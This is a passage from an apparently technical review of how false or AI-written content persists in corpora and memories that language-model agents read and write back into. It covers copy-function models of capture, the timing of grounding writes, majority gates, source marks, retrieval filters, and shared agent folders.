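Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads to recovery, but their counts suggest that the larger problem is how rarely agents look for independent evidence. With the cautious prompt, an agent accepted the false claim and then found such evidence in only 23 runs. The numbers are small, but in 17 of those runs the agent dropped the claim.

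Extra reasoning lowered the rate of false recommendations in Bi and colleagues' test, by 10 points for Kimi K3 and 16 for Qwen3.8-27B under the standard prompt. In Luo and Chen's test it raised the rate by 18 and 9 points for two smaller models, and a sceptical prompt also backfired on several models. The ability to search may also explain why extra reasoning had opposite effects, since Bi and colleagues' agents could use it to plan another search, while Luo and Chen's models could only reason further about the same altered pages and often invented popular support for the fake brand.

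### A false account that keeps arriving

*Spiral of Silence* planted its false documents once. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) studied a closed loop in which outside sources repeat the falsehood in every round. The experiment covered twelve facts. One was that a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars took place in Washington, which the false account changed to Houston.

Each of four models wrote two short articles per round for five rounds. Every article drew on twelve items. Six gave the false account, two gave the true one, and two gave background. From round three, Liu filled the last two places with either the model's own previous articles or more outside items, three quarters of which were false.

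In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when earlier articles were returned to the corpus and in 85 of 96 when they weren't, a difference of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 14). The number of articles that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14, though that drop could be due to chance (interval −23 to +6 points). If the drop is real, the claim persisted in a weaker form, as something that "some posts" report.

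Most of this persistence came from the outside supply, since the claim was in 89% of articles even without feedback. The feedback loop added seven more articles containing the claim, six of them from Kimi K2.6.

Liu also tested whether removing the false detail from earlier articles would stop it from spreading. In one article, an edit changed "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". The next article still said that most community posts placed the event in Houston, because the outside items still did. Across the twelve facts, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 71 of 96 articles when the earlier text was intact and in 72 of 96 after the edits. The test is weak because many of the earlier articles didn't qualify for an edit. Even so, removing the false detail from model-written copies is unlikely to help much while the original source keeps publishing it.

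## When does a false claim take over a corpus that agents write themselves?

In Liu's experiment, outside sources kept repeating the false account, so most of its persistence did not come from the loop. The Baldrix experiment, *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, removes that outside supply. After the first ten records, everything added to the store comes from the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues found that such a store usually ends up either almost entirely false or mostly true, and that the same model can produce either result. They measured this pattern carefully but couldn't explain it. In their tests, real facts were also much harder to corrupt than invented ones.

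### Ten records and 150 answers

Each run has one topic, such as the revenue of an invented company. The store starts with ten records, and either one or nine of them contain a false figure. At each of the 150 steps, the model uses eight different records drawn at random to answer a plain question, and its answer becomes a new record, so the store ends with 160. The prompt doesn't include the true figure or a warning that records may be wrong.

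The main results come from 220 runs, each of which started with nine false records out of ten. Five open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters ran once on each of 44 topics. A run counts as captured if more than half of the final store is false. Any wrong figure counts as false, including new ones the model made up.

The numbers below apply only when records are retrieved at random, because capture rates changed a great deal when Chen and colleagues used a retriever that ranks records by embedding.

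### How one answer changes the false share

Suppose the store has *n* records and a share *f* of them are false. The model adds one record. Let *X* be 1 if the new record is false and 0 if it is true. The new false share is

*f*′ = (*nf* + *X*)/(*n* + 1),

so the change is

*f*′ − *f* = (*X* − *f*)/(*n* + 1).

To get the average change, replace *X* with the probability that the new record is false. This depends on which records the model happens to draw. If *j* of the eight records are false, the copy function γ(*j*/8) gives the probability of a false answer. Averaging over the possible draws gives

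*G*(*f*) = Σ P(*j*) γ(*j*/8),

and the expected change in the false share is

(*G*(*f*) − *f*)/(*n* + 1).

Chen and colleagues write the same equation with *n* in the denominator, which makes little difference once the store is large. On average, the false share of the store rises when the share of the model's answers that are false is larger than it, and falls when that share is smaller. If γ(φ) = φ, the two shares are always equal. This is the neutral copying from the section on rare facts, in which the false share isn't pulled toward any particular value.

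The store also has a ceiling. If it starts with *T* true records and never deletes anything, those *T* records are still there at the end, so

*f* ≤ (*n* − *T*)/*n*.

Starting records stay in the corpus, so they limit the false share at the end of a run, when there are 160 records. If one of the ten starting records is true, the false share can't exceed 159/160, or 0.994. If nine are true, it can't exceed 151/160, or 0.944. A run that starts with nine false records can't end with a false share below 9/160, or 0.056.

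At the ceiling, 159 of the 160 records are false. The one true record is still in the store, but a draw of eight records includes it only 5% of the time, and the model then sees it alongside seven false ones.

### Most runs end near an edge

The first 15 runs, which covered three topics, split into two groups. Eight ended with a false share of 0.306 or less and seven with 0.512 or more. Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the 44 new topics to see whether more runs would end between those two values. Of the 220 runs, 39 ended in the lower group, 173 in the upper group and only eight (3.6%) in between. If the final shares had been spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 20.6% would have fallen between 0.306 and 0.512.

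The mean final share across all 220 runs was 0.79, but only 18 runs ended within 0.10 of it. The mean was 0.16 in the lower group and 0.95 in the upper group.

The gap depends on the model giving more false answers when it reads more false records. Restricting answers to true or false does not produce the gap on its own. Chen and colleagues checked this by replacing the model with a random number generator that gave a false answer 30% of the time, whatever was in the store. The gap disappeared, and 113 of 300 runs ended between 0.35 and 0.50.

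Two runs of Google's gemma-3-27b show how the split develops. Chen and colleagues picked the model's runs with the lowest and highest final false shares. In both, seven of the first eight records drawn were false.

| Answers so far | Escaping run: latest answer | False share | Captured run: latest answer | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 0.818 | False | 0.909 |
| 2 | True | 0.750 | False | 0.917 |
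| 3 | False | 0.769 | False | 0.923 |
| 4 | True | 0.714 | False | 0.929 |
| 21 | True | 0.323 | False | 0.968 |
| 150 | True | 0.069 | False | 0.994 |

By the end, the model had given the true figure 148 times out of 150 in the first run and never in the second. Chen and colleagues write that nothing external distinguishes the two runs, but they also note that the random seed selects the topic. The runs therefore covered different companies and figures, and the model may have been more likely to accept one false figure than the other. To show that chance alone can produce such different outcomes, they would have to repeat one topic with different random draws.

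Larger models were no safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each ran on 20 of the topics, again starting with nine false records. Claude was captured in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14, for a combined rate of 85%. Chen and colleagues had predicted less than 50%, because the largest of their five open models had been captured least often. They call this the frontier test, but both models were well behind the leading ones when the paper appeared in September 2026. The result shows that capture isn't limited to small models, but it doesn't show how current models would behave.

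### What the copy function can reproduce

Chen and colleagues tested whether the copy function captures everything that matters about a model by replacing the model with a simple program. The program drew eight records, counted the false ones, and gave a false answer with the model's measured probability for that count. The researchers fitted no other numbers to the results.

The table shows the copying rates from the 44 topics, the share of real runs that ended in capture, and the shares from two simulations. One simulation used copying rates from the original three topics, and the other used rates from the same 44 topics whose results it had to reproduce.

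| Model | Copying rate, 4 of 8 false | 6 of 8 false | 7 of 8 false | Captured, real runs | Simulated, 3 topics | Simulated, 44 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 3% | 10% | 93% | 68.2% | 8.5% | 61.4% |
| granite-4.1-8b | 27% | 59% | 86% | 70.5% | 52.2% | 79.5% |
| phi-4 | 21% | 52% | 91% | 72.7% | 39.8% | 80.7% |
| ministral-8b | 21% | 71% | 86% | 81.8% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| qwen3-8b | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

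All five models gave a false answer essentially every time when all eight records were false. With one false record out of eight, they did so at most 5% of the time.

Simulations using copying rates from three topics badly underestimated capture for four of the five models. Those using rates from 44 topics were much more accurate, but this was an easy test because the rates came from the same runs the simulations were reproducing. Chen and colleagues therefore measured copying rates on half of the topics and predicted capture on the other half. These predictions were off by about 7 to 8 percentage points on average, compared with 28 for the three-topic rates. For GPT-4o, a simulation using its own copying rates predicted 90% capture, but the actual figure was 70%.

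The large jump for gemma-3-27b between six and seven false records shows why the first answer can matter so much. At the start, eight draws from ten records include the single true one 80% of the time. Using the rates in the table, the chance that the first answer is false is

0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.94.

The second answer has a 95% chance of being false if the first is false, but a 51% chance if the first is true, because the store then has two true records out of eleven. A single early true answer therefore gives the store a good chance of recovering.

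### Where the copy function breaks down

The simulations all start with nine false records, so a problem with the copy function can't be seen in them. Chen and colleagues also ran gemma-3-27b from three other starting points, with 20 topics for each.

| False records at the start | Runs captured |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 50% |
| 3 of 10 | 70% |
| 5 of 10 | 75% |
| 9 of 10 (44 topics) | 68% |

The copying rates in the previous table are too low to explain these results. In that table, gemma-3-27b gives a false answer only about 3% of the time when half of the records it reads are false. If a run started with five false records and that rate held, 150 answers would add about five more, far short of a majority. But 15 of the 20 runs ended in capture. Even when runs started with a single false record, the false claim took over the store in half of them.

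The way the rates were pooled may be responsible. In a run that starts with nine false records and ends in capture, the model almost never reads a mostly true set of records. The low copying rates for mostly true sets therefore come almost entirely from topics on which the store was recovering. If the model favours the false figure on some topics from the start, those topics would contribute very little to these rates, and the pooled rate would be too low for them.

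Differences between topics would also fit the finding that final false shares were correlated across models run on the same topic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that copying depends on more than the share of false records, since rates from three topics did not hold for the others. Their copy function summarises runs on many topics from one starting point. It doesn't appear to be a fixed property of a model that would predict the outcome from any starting point.

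In 200 further runs, the nine false records disagreed with each other, giving three different false figures. The five models were captured 87% of the time when the figures differed by one digit and 97% when they were far apart. A model's copying depended on how many false records it read and hardly at all on whether they agreed. The false figure a model repeated first also tended to crowd out the other two. Disagreement evidently gives little protection against an invented figure in a small store, although the previous section suggested that planted documents do more damage when they share a false answer.

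### When can one false record spread?

The copy function leads to a simple threshold. Suppose exactly one of *n* records is false. Eight random draws include it with probability 8/*n*, and the model then gives a false answer with probability γ(1/8). If the model makes no errors when all eight records are true, the chance that the next record is false is

(8/*n*) × γ(1/8).

The current false share is 1/*n*. The share therefore grows on average only if 8γ(1/8) is greater than 1, or

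γ(1/8) > 1/8.

If the model reads *k* records at a time, a lone false record tends to spread when the model copies its claim more than 1/*k* of the time from sets where exactly one record is false. A high copying rate when most of the records are false doesn't help a lone false record spread, because the model rarely reads such a set.

By the same reasoning, when only one record is true, the false share rises on average only if γ(7/8) is above 7/8, or 87.5%. The five models' rates were between 86% and 93%, so a store with nine false records out of ten starts close to a tipping point. This may be why, for most of the models, the false share rose in some runs and fell in others.

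A single false document can be far more persuasive in other settings. In Zhu and colleagues' test of research agents, one misleading document led to false conclusions in 54.7% of reports, and five raised that only to 58.3%. Chen and colleagues' models, by contrast, usually ignored a single false record. The difference probably comes from the other documents. In the Baldrix store, the seven other records all give the correct figure, while a research agent may find no page that directly contradicts the false one. If such research agents wrote their reports back into a store, a single false claim could be well above the threshold.

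### Testing the threshold on real facts

The topics so far were all invented, so the models had no knowledge of their own to check the records against. Chen and colleagues repeated the loop with 36 facts from Wikidata, a public database, each pairing a place with its capital. The planted false answer was another real capital. They first asked each question ten times with an empty store to measure how well the models already knew the answer. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%.

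The loop runs used granite-4.1-8b and ministral-8b. Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on the 360 runs that started with one false record out of ten. For each run, they predicted whether the false share would end above or below its starting value of 0.1 by comparing γ(1/8) with 1/8. The prediction was right in 353 of the 360 runs, and in 39 of 40 in a comparison group on invented topics.

The threshold's 98% accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the false share fell in most runs. The paper's figures imply that only about 19 of the 360 runs ended in capture, so guessing "falls" every time would have been right in up to about 95% of runs. The copying rate was also measured in the same run it was used to predict, and a run in which the model often repeats a lone false record will tend to end with more false records. The test shows that the threshold is consistent with these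 runs, but not that it can predict new ones. A fairer test would measure the copying rate in the first few answers and use topics on which the false share rises in about half of the runs.

The Wikidata runs provide better evidence about prior knowledge, which made the models less likely to repeat a false claim but often did not prevent it. When all eight records were false, the models gave a false answer 71% of the time for the third of facts where their prior knowledge was weakest and 41% of the time for the third where it was strongest.

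Even for the capitals the models knew least, the copying rate was lower than the 100% for invented figures. Chen and colleagues couldn't explain this gap. They conclude that the invented topics give an upper bound on copying. When runs started with nine false records, about 17% of those on real facts ended in capture, according to the paper's breakdown, compared with 76% for the same two models on invented topics.

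*FutureBench* (2026), a test of conflicts between what models know and what they read, also found that knowledge gives some protection. DeepSeek-V3 adopted a false answer for 91.6% of the items it didn't know, compared with 79.9% overall. This protection weakened in a second condition, called Verify, where all five models compared adopted false answers more often and the increase was larger for items they knew. GPT-5.1's overall rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8%.

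These results suggest that a false claim is most likely to take over a store when the model has no knowledge of the subject. That describes much of what an organisation would put in an agent's memory, such as its own sales figures or a customer's address.

### Why the average change doesn't predict the outcome

The equation for the average change gives one direction for each false share, so following it exactly from a given starting point leads to a single ending. However, four of the five models had some runs that ended near each edge. Chen and colleagues also found that the equation predicted an initial fall in the false share for four of the five models, but most of those models' runs ended in capture.

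Part of this mismatch comes from the formula for the average, *G*(*f*), which treats the eight draws as independent and so includes cases where the model reads several true records. The program draws each record at most once, so this can't happen in a store with only one true record. With this corrected, the copying rates from 44 topics give a 94% chance of a false first answer for gemma-3-27b, 93% for phi-4 and 92% for qwen3-8b, all above the starting share of 90%. The chance is 89% for the other two models. The equation then predicts that the false share will rise slightly for the first three models and fall slightly for the other two.

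The average change in the false share still can't predict how any one run will end. For gemma-3-27b, the false share rises by an average of only 0.004 after one answer. But each answer either raises it by 0.009 or lowers it by 0.082, and the next answer depends on which of these happened.

A process in which the chance *G*(*p*) of adding a false record depends on the current false share *p* is a generalised Pólya urn. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) gives the standard result that the share converges to a stable fixed point, where *G*(*p*) = *p* and the slope of *G* is at most 1, so that the share tends to return after a small disturbance. There can be more than one such point, and *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008) adds that the share has a positive probability of ending at each of them. Which one it reaches depends on chance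 in the early draws.

For a large store, the slope of *G* at the all-false end is 8 × (1 − γ(7/8)), so that end is stable only if γ(7/8) is at least 87.5%. By the pooled rates, gemma-3-27b, phi-4 and qwen3-8b meet this condition. Granite-4.1-8b and ministral-8b narrowly miss it at 86%, so their captured stores should eventually recover, but extremely slowly. From a false share of 0.99, the share would fall by less than 0.001 while the store doubled in size.

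The theorem shows that two outcomes are possible, but it assumes that each answer depends only on the current share. That assumption seems to fail in Chen and colleagues' data, and the team withdrew several explanations that relied on it or on too few topics.

| Explanation they withdrew | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The outcome is decided early because each new record changes a larger store less. | This limit still allows a swing to either edge during the first 49 steps. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction by step 2 already matched the outcome. |
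| The endings differ because independent random draws add up. | Starting with 80 records instead of 10 should then make the spread of endings 2.83 times smaller. It became only 1.07 times smaller. |
| A run locks in once all eight retrieved records agree. | All 219 runs that reached this point later drew a mixed set. |
| Models that copy more in their first few answers are captured more often. | The correlation was at least 0.92 on three topics, but between 0.31 and 0.80 on 44 topics, which could be chance with only five models. |
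| The three-topic simulations failed because of how the program filled in missing copying rates. | It filled in rates only for qwen3-8b, the one model that the simulation got right. |

They also dropped the idea that capture and escape are about equally likely, because the split was 8 to 7 in the first runs but 39 to 173 in the larger set.

The second row of the table is the most informative because it shows that a larger starting store made little difference. If chance in the draws had caused the split, a larger store should have brought the endings closer together, since each early answer would matter less. Chen and colleagues conclude that successive answers in a run are correlated in some way they haven't identified. A lasting preference for one figure on a given topic would create such a correlation. It would also explain why the size of the store mattered so little and why the direction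 was often clear after a couple of answers. The outcome would then depend more on the topic and less on luck in the first draws.

### Stores that overwrite old records

The ceiling and the persistence of the true record both depend on never deleting anything, but many agent memories replace old records. In *RoMeRL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a memory for agents that repeat tasks and learn from their attempts. Each task has two slots for successful attempts and two for failures, and new attempts can replace old ones.

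To analyse errors in such a memory, they treat each slot as either sound or erroneous. Suppose a sound slot becomes erroneous with probability *a* at each update, and an erroneous one becomes sound with probability *b*. If *p* is the chance that a slot is erroneous now, the chance after the next update is

*p*′ = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*).

When this stops changing, *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If 5% of sound slots go wrong at each update and 20% of erroneous ones are corrected, a fifth of the slots are erroneous in the long run. The starting share doesn't matter, and an error lasts five updates on average. (Yang and colleagues state the result as an upper limit, with *a* as the highest possible error rate and *b* as the lowest possible correction rate.)

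Runs of Chen and colleagues' store do not all approach the same long-run level of this kind. Old records stay forever, so early answers can have a lasting effect. Chen and colleagues point out that neither result carries over to a store where records can be replaced, because replacement removes the ceiling.

Yang and colleagues tested how quickly their system removed bad records, though they didn't estimate *a* and *b* for it. They blanked the key instruction in 10% of the first-round records, then ran the memory for ten rounds on operating-system tasks. Replacement removed most of the faulty records within three rounds. At the end, 0.15% of the records in their memory were faulty, compared with 1.02% in MemRL, a growing memory. In MemRL, an agent that read a blanked record then stored another record with the same fault.

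These agents had an advantage over Chen and colleagues' agents because every task ended in a measurable success or failure, and the memory used that result to select what to keep. A blank instruction is also easier to detect than a plausible wrong figure. Replacing records doesn't by itself favour true ones. If the model copies the claim found in most of the records, *a* goes up and *b* goes down as errors spread, so there may again be two possible endings. An overwriting store could then do worse than an append-only one, because it can delete the last true record.

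When a shared memory also takes in outside information, the loop of agents reading and writing it may contribute few of the falsehoods. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared agents that could read their shared memory with agents that couldn't. Without access, agents built on one family of commercial models proposed about a quarter as many records (2.2 per test setting instead of 8.3), but the number of false records that entered the memory only fell from 28 to 27. In this test, the falsehoods came from the outside feeds, and the loop mostly added statements that agreed with them. Those statements could still do harm if the memory treated agreement as a sign of truth, but the study did not test this.

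## Does a polluted corpus recover when fresh human data arrives?

On the real web, people keep publishing, and an organisation can add corrections to its own records. These additions may bring one kind of recovery without another. The false or AI-written share of the corpus can fall, human text can return to the top search results, and the answers can become correct or varied again.

After three rounds, the lighthouse corpus from the first section held eleven documents, six of which gave the wrong year, and the top three results were all model-written pages that gave the year as 1877. If five people then each publish a new page with the right year, the share of documents with the wrong year falls from 55% to 38%. But if the retriever still ranks the same three pages first, the human share of the top three stays at zero and the model keeps answering 1877. If one new page does reach the top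 three, the model reads it alongside two pages that contradict it, and may still get the year wrong.

### How far new documents dilute old ones

Adding *R* true documents to a corpus of *n* leaves the number of false ones unchanged, so the false share becomes

*f*′ = *f* × *n*/(*n* + *R*).

The same formula gives the AI-written share when people add human documents. Adding fifteen true records to a store of ten that was 90% false cut the false share to 36% (9 of 25). Adding them to a store of 145 with the same false share cut it only to 82%. Halving the false share takes as many true documents as the corpus already holds, so the number needed rises if people wait while the corpus grows.

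New human documents contain errors too. If a share *e* of them is false, adding them cannot bring the false share of a more polluted corpus below *e*, however many arrive.

The formula describes a single batch, whereas people publish continuously. If people write a share *h* of all new documents, the human share of the corpus eventually approaches *h*, whatever it was at the start. The false share responds more slowly, because the models keep copying old errors. Suppose that all the human documents are true, and that the models copy neutrally, so a model-written document is false with probability *f*. The expected change in the false share with each new document is then

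((1 − *h*)*f* − *f*)/(*n* + 1) = −*hf*/(*n* + 1),

which means that the expected false share falls roughly in proportion to *n*⁻ʰ. If people write half of the new documents, the corpus has to grow fourfold before the false share halves. If they write a tenth, it has to grow about a thousandfold. Models that follow a false majority more closely than neutral copying would slow this down further, and could stop it altogether.

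### True records placed early or late

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of timing in the Baldrix store, starting with nine false records out of ten. They added fifteen *grounding writes*, records from outside the loop that are known to be true, to the model's own 150 answers. They added them in the first fifteen steps, at even intervals, or in the last fifteen steps. All three schedules add the same number of true records, so the results should not differ if only the proportion of verified data matters. The team then repeated the experiment with five and with forty-five grounding writes.

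The table gives the share of runs that ended in capture. Without grounding, the figure was 47%.

| Grounding writes | Early | Evenly spaced | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Early grounding did best each time, and the capture rate was the same with forty-five late records as with none. Before running the fifteen-write experiment, Chen and colleagues set a criterion that early grounding should lower the capture rate by at least 33 percentage points, but it lowered it by only 27. They attributed the shortfall to two models, one that was captured under every schedule and one that never was. Those two models also weaken the claim that the order of the schedules held in all five models, because only the other three could show an order.

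The percentages are rough because each comes from fifteen runs (five models on the same three topics), so a single run changes a percentage by almost seven points. Chen and colleagues accidentally repeated the fifteen-write experiment with identical settings, and two of the three rates changed by one run. The 47% baseline is even less reliable, since the same set-up without grounding ended in capture in 79% of 220 runs.

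The result for late grounding also follows partly from the definition of capture. When the forty-five late writes begin, after 105 answers, a store in which the model has always copied the falsehood holds 114 false records out of 115. Even if every remaining answer were true, 114 of the final 205 records (56%) would be false, and the run would still count as captured. With fifteen late writes, at least 82% of the final records in such a store would be false. We therefore can't tell from these capture rates whether late corrections changed what the model wrote.

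A larger, more informative experiment used 44 new topics, with 220 runs for each schedule and 45, 75 or 120 grounding writes. Chen and colleagues report the final false share relative to the highest share the store could have reached. Readers can use this to estimate how many of the model's own answers were false.

| Grounding writes | False answers, early | False answers, evenly spaced | False answers, late |
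|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 56% | 65% | 76% |
| 75 | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 120 | 54% | 57% | 66% |

Without grounding, about 78% of the answers on these topics were false. Early grounding again did best, and the evidence was much stronger this time. Adding 45 early records lowered the share of false answers by about 20 percentage points, and adding 120 lowered it by only two more. The extra records still lowered the false share of the store, but mostly by dilution.

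Adding forty-five true records late in each run prevented only about four false answers per run, although the model gave its last forty-five answers while those records were arriving. So once the falsehood was established, adding true records changed the store much more than it changed the answers.

Late corrections may still help. The runs stopped as soon as the last correction was added, when up to 78% of a captured store would have been false. At the pooled copying rates from the last section, gemma-3-27b would give a false answer only about 45% of the time when reading from such a store, so the false share should have started to fall if the runs had continued. This is a guess, because those rates predicted runs from other starting points poorly, but a longer run would be easy to do and might give quite different results.

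Early grounding was also weaker than the dilution arithmetic suggests. The drop to 36% assumes that all fifteen true records arrive before the model writes anything, but in the experiment they arrived one per step, alongside the model's answers. If the model had kept repeating the falsehood, 24 of the 40 records (60%) would have been false after fifteen steps. Adding all the corrections before the agents started would probably have worked better than any of the three schedules.

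### A gate that admits only majority answers

Another approach is to control what the model adds. Chen and colleagues tried a gate that stored the model's answer only if it agreed with most of the records the model had just read. With all five models, as they had predicted, the gate helped or made no difference when the store was mostly true and did harm when it was mostly false.

The starting records more or less guarantee this. If nine of the ten are false, any eight of them include at least seven false ones, so the gate rejects the true answer even when the model gives it, and the store fills with falsehoods. If only one of the ten is false, the gate rejects every false answer for the same reason. Three of the models ran again on seven new topics with nine false records at the start. Without the gate, the average share of false records at the end was 0.73, 0.75 and 0.93. With it, all three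 ended at 0.99, almost exactly the highest share possible.

The gate therefore removed any ability the models had to recover on their own. An organisation that applied the same rule to outside documents would also reject the corrections that a polluted store needs most. Chen and colleagues caution that this was the simplest possible gate. Their result may not apply to gates like the deployed one they cite, which weighs five features of a record, including how recent it is and how much it adds.

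### Marks that identify the source

Marking each record with its source might lead models to give less weight to their own earlier answers. Chen and colleagues expected these marks to lower capture in stores of mostly false records. The marks lowered capture for only two of the five models and the copying rate for three. One model's copying rate fell from 80% to 22%, and another's rose from 31% to 58%.

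Marking a record's source is useful only if the source helps predict whether the record is true. In this store it doesn't, because nine of the ten original records are false, and the model's own answers are about as reliable as the records it reads. The same marks might be more useful to an organisation with carefully checked original records.

Uninformative marks can even do harm. Chen and colleagues compared accurate, misleading and random marks. With random marks, the final false share was 0.86, higher than the 0.66 one might expect if they had no effect of their own, which is about halfway between the results for accurate and misleading marks. For all five models, the result with random marks was closer to the result with misleading marks than to the result with accurate ones. The test covered only three topics, but it is a reason to check whether a label tracks accuracy before adding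 it to every document.

### Getting human text back into the results

Random retrieval gives a new record the same chance of being read as an old one, but a ranked search may not. Chen and colleagues applied BM25 to stores like the Baldrix one and found that every record about the company got the same score, because the records differ only in the revenue figure, which the question doesn't contain. Ties went to the oldest records, so a correction added later would have lowered the share of false records in the store without reaching the model.

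Web pages differ in more than one digit, so exact ties should be rare, but model-written pages still pushed human text down the ranking in the *Spiral of Silence* loop. Chen and colleagues tested two filters there, both of which filtered the search results without changing the corpus.

The source filter kept the five highest-ranked documents that a detector of ChatGPT's writing classed as human. The diversity filter measured the overlap among the top five documents using Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.4, the filter dropped the document that contributed most to the overlap, added the next one in the ranking and measured again.

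On Natural Questions, human text quickly disappeared from the top five places without a filter. With the source filter, it still held over 30% of those places after ten rounds. The diversity filter kept only a little human text there. The human share was still declining under both filters when the experiment ended.

The source filter made answers less accurate on all four question sets, and on TriviaQA the average exact-match score fell by more than 14%. The diversity filter maintained or improved accuracy, and usually improved retrieval as well. An operator would have to choose between keeping more human text and getting more correct answers, at least with a detector of this quality.

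Chen and colleagues suggest that the detector threw out useful human documents by mistake. Losing correct model-written documents probably contributed too. On TriviaQA, adding the models' first documents had made a correct answer more likely to appear in the top five results under all ten retrieval set-ups. Even a perfect detector would have removed those documents and lost that gain.

An imperfect detector also leaves a lot of generated text behind. This one was better at removing text by GPT-3.5-Turbo, Qwen and ChatGLM3 than text by the other two models. By round ten, the loop had produced fifty documents for each question. A detector that misses one in ten would leave five, enough to fill the top five results if they outrank the human pages.

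Druck and Smith list similar remedies for answer collapse but did not test them. They suggest filtering out AI text and near-duplicates, and prompting or training a model to favour variety or rely more on its own knowledge. They are cautious about detection because detectors do poorly on text from unfamiliar models or text altered to fool them. In their simulations, one self-authored article could be enough to start a collapse, so missing even a few might matter. They also point out that removing near-duplicates helps only if different and relevant pages exist, and that pages sometimes agree because there is a real consensus.

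The two filters in *Spiral of Silence* ran throughout the loop, so the results show how well they slow the loss of human text from search results. To test repair, an experimenter could run the loop for ten rounds without a filter, then switch one on. Since the corpus never loses a document, a perfect source filter would immediately restore the original search results.

### Why real data does more in retraining

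Studies of retraining give more reason for optimism about real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argued that models can avoid collapse if each generation's text is added to the real data instead of replacing it.

The reason is easiest to see with a model that only estimates an average. Each generation estimates it from the training data, then produces a new batch of the same size centred on its estimate. Let *v* be the variance that one batch of random data adds to the estimate. If each batch replaces the one before, the errors pile up, and the variance after *t* generations is *tv*. If the batches accumulate, the newest makes up only 1/*t* of the data in generation *t*, so its error adds only *v*/*t*². The total is

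*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *v*. After ten generations, the variance is 10*v* with replacement and 1.55*v* with accumulation. The same constant appears in the title of a follow-up by Dey and Donoho (2024), *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*. Accumulation is not the only remedy that researchers have studied. Gillman and colleagues (2024), for example, looked at loops in which a correction function stabilises the training.

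Damage can be bounded without the corpus recovering, and the average can be good even when rare cases are lost. Le's models, for example, forgot the rarely mentioned people even though every generation trained on some true statements.

Keeping the real data is evidently not enough when models learn from what they read. The reading loops in this section already keep their old data as new data arrives. The Baldrix store never deletes a record, but a false claim still took it over in 79% of the 220 runs. The *Spiral of Silence* corpus kept every human document, but by round ten people had written less than 10% of the top 50 results.

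Part of the difference is that retraining averages over a whole dataset, as the first section explained. Chen and colleagues also point out that the retraining studies assume real data are available in every generation and can be reused without limit, so there is no need to decide when to add them. A true record in a store may also stay forever, but it can influence an answer only when the retriever returns it. If outside corrections are limited, their timing matters as well as their number.

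### Human pages after a collapse

The obvious next experiment is to let answers collapse and then publish new human pages. The late grounding runs come closest, but they cover one figure at a time, retrieval is random and the corrections are always true. Druck and Smith added no new human pages in *RAG Collapse*, so its 79.6% collapse rate applies to the case where people have stopped publishing.

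Continued human publishing could change that figure a lot or very little. About three quarters of the Search runs collapsed even though the original pages stayed in the pool. New human-written pages would have some advantages over those originals, since they can contain things no earlier page mentions, such as a streamer who became popular last month, and language-model rankers tend to move recent pages up. But new AI-written pages would get the same boost.

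GPT-5.2 Chat cited self-authored articles at a rate of 38.9% and human-written pages at 7.4%, so it might take roughly five human pages to offset one self-authored article. Citations are only a proxy for influence, and the rates come from a single round, before most answers had collapsed.

A proper test would start from a collapsed Search run and add human pages at several rates, with some pages repeating old information and others containing new names. A parallel run would add the same number of pages written by other models, to separate the effect of human authorship from the effect of adding any new page. The experimenters would need to track the human share of the pool, the human share of the retrieved text and the variety of the answers separately, since the human share of the pool could rise for many rounds before the variety of the answers changed.

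They would also have to decide what counts as a human page. Druck and Smith give the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article without AI. An AI detector would correctly classify the page as human, but the list would still be ChatGPT's answer, and a model that retrieved the page would have one more source supporting that answer.

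## Can a shared corpus make agents better instead?

Developers also build shared corpora on purpose, so that agents can learn from earlier work. In two such projects, agents that could read earlier agents' writing got better results than agents that couldn't. One explanation is that these agents work on scored problems. A program that runs too slowly gets a bad score, but a bad list of Twitch streamers goes undetected because nothing scores it. The evidence partly supports this explanation, but stored lessons can also hold agents back on scored tasks.

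### Four agents and a common folder

In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had several copies of one agent work on the same problem for hours while sharing a folder. The folder holds every attempted solution with its score, notes recording the agents' conclusions, and "skills", reusable procedures that often include code. Each agent edits its own copy of the program. When it submits a version, a scoring program hidden from the agents runs it and adds the result to the folder. The agents don't message each other. Automatic prompts remind them to write notes, to organise the notes every ten submissions, and to try something different after five submissions without improvement.

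One of the problems was to speed up a small program on a simulated processor. In one note, an agent recorded a change that cut the running time from 1,187 to 1,181 clock cycles and explained why it worked. The agent added that a similar change elsewhere had slowed the program, and listed what to try next.

Qu and colleagues first compared a single agent with three systems in which fixed rules decide which earlier solutions the model sees. All four used Claude Opus 4.6. The single agent matched or beat the others on all eleven problems, which came from mathematics and computer systems. They count eight new records, but only six beat the previous best at the precision shown in their results table. This comparison mostly tests whether an agent should run its own search. Three other comparisons are more informative about the shared folder.

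- **Notes and skills.** When the experimenters stopped a single agent from writing notes and skills, its best program took 1,601 cycles instead of 1,350. It also did worse on a scheduling problem and on a puzzle about packing shapes into a grid. The agent was reading its own notes here, so this shows the value of keeping notes but not of sharing them.
- **More agents.** Four agents with a shared folder got the program down to 1,103 cycles, against a previous record of 1,363. In the packing puzzle, they filled 84.2% of the grid, compared with 80.2% for one agent.
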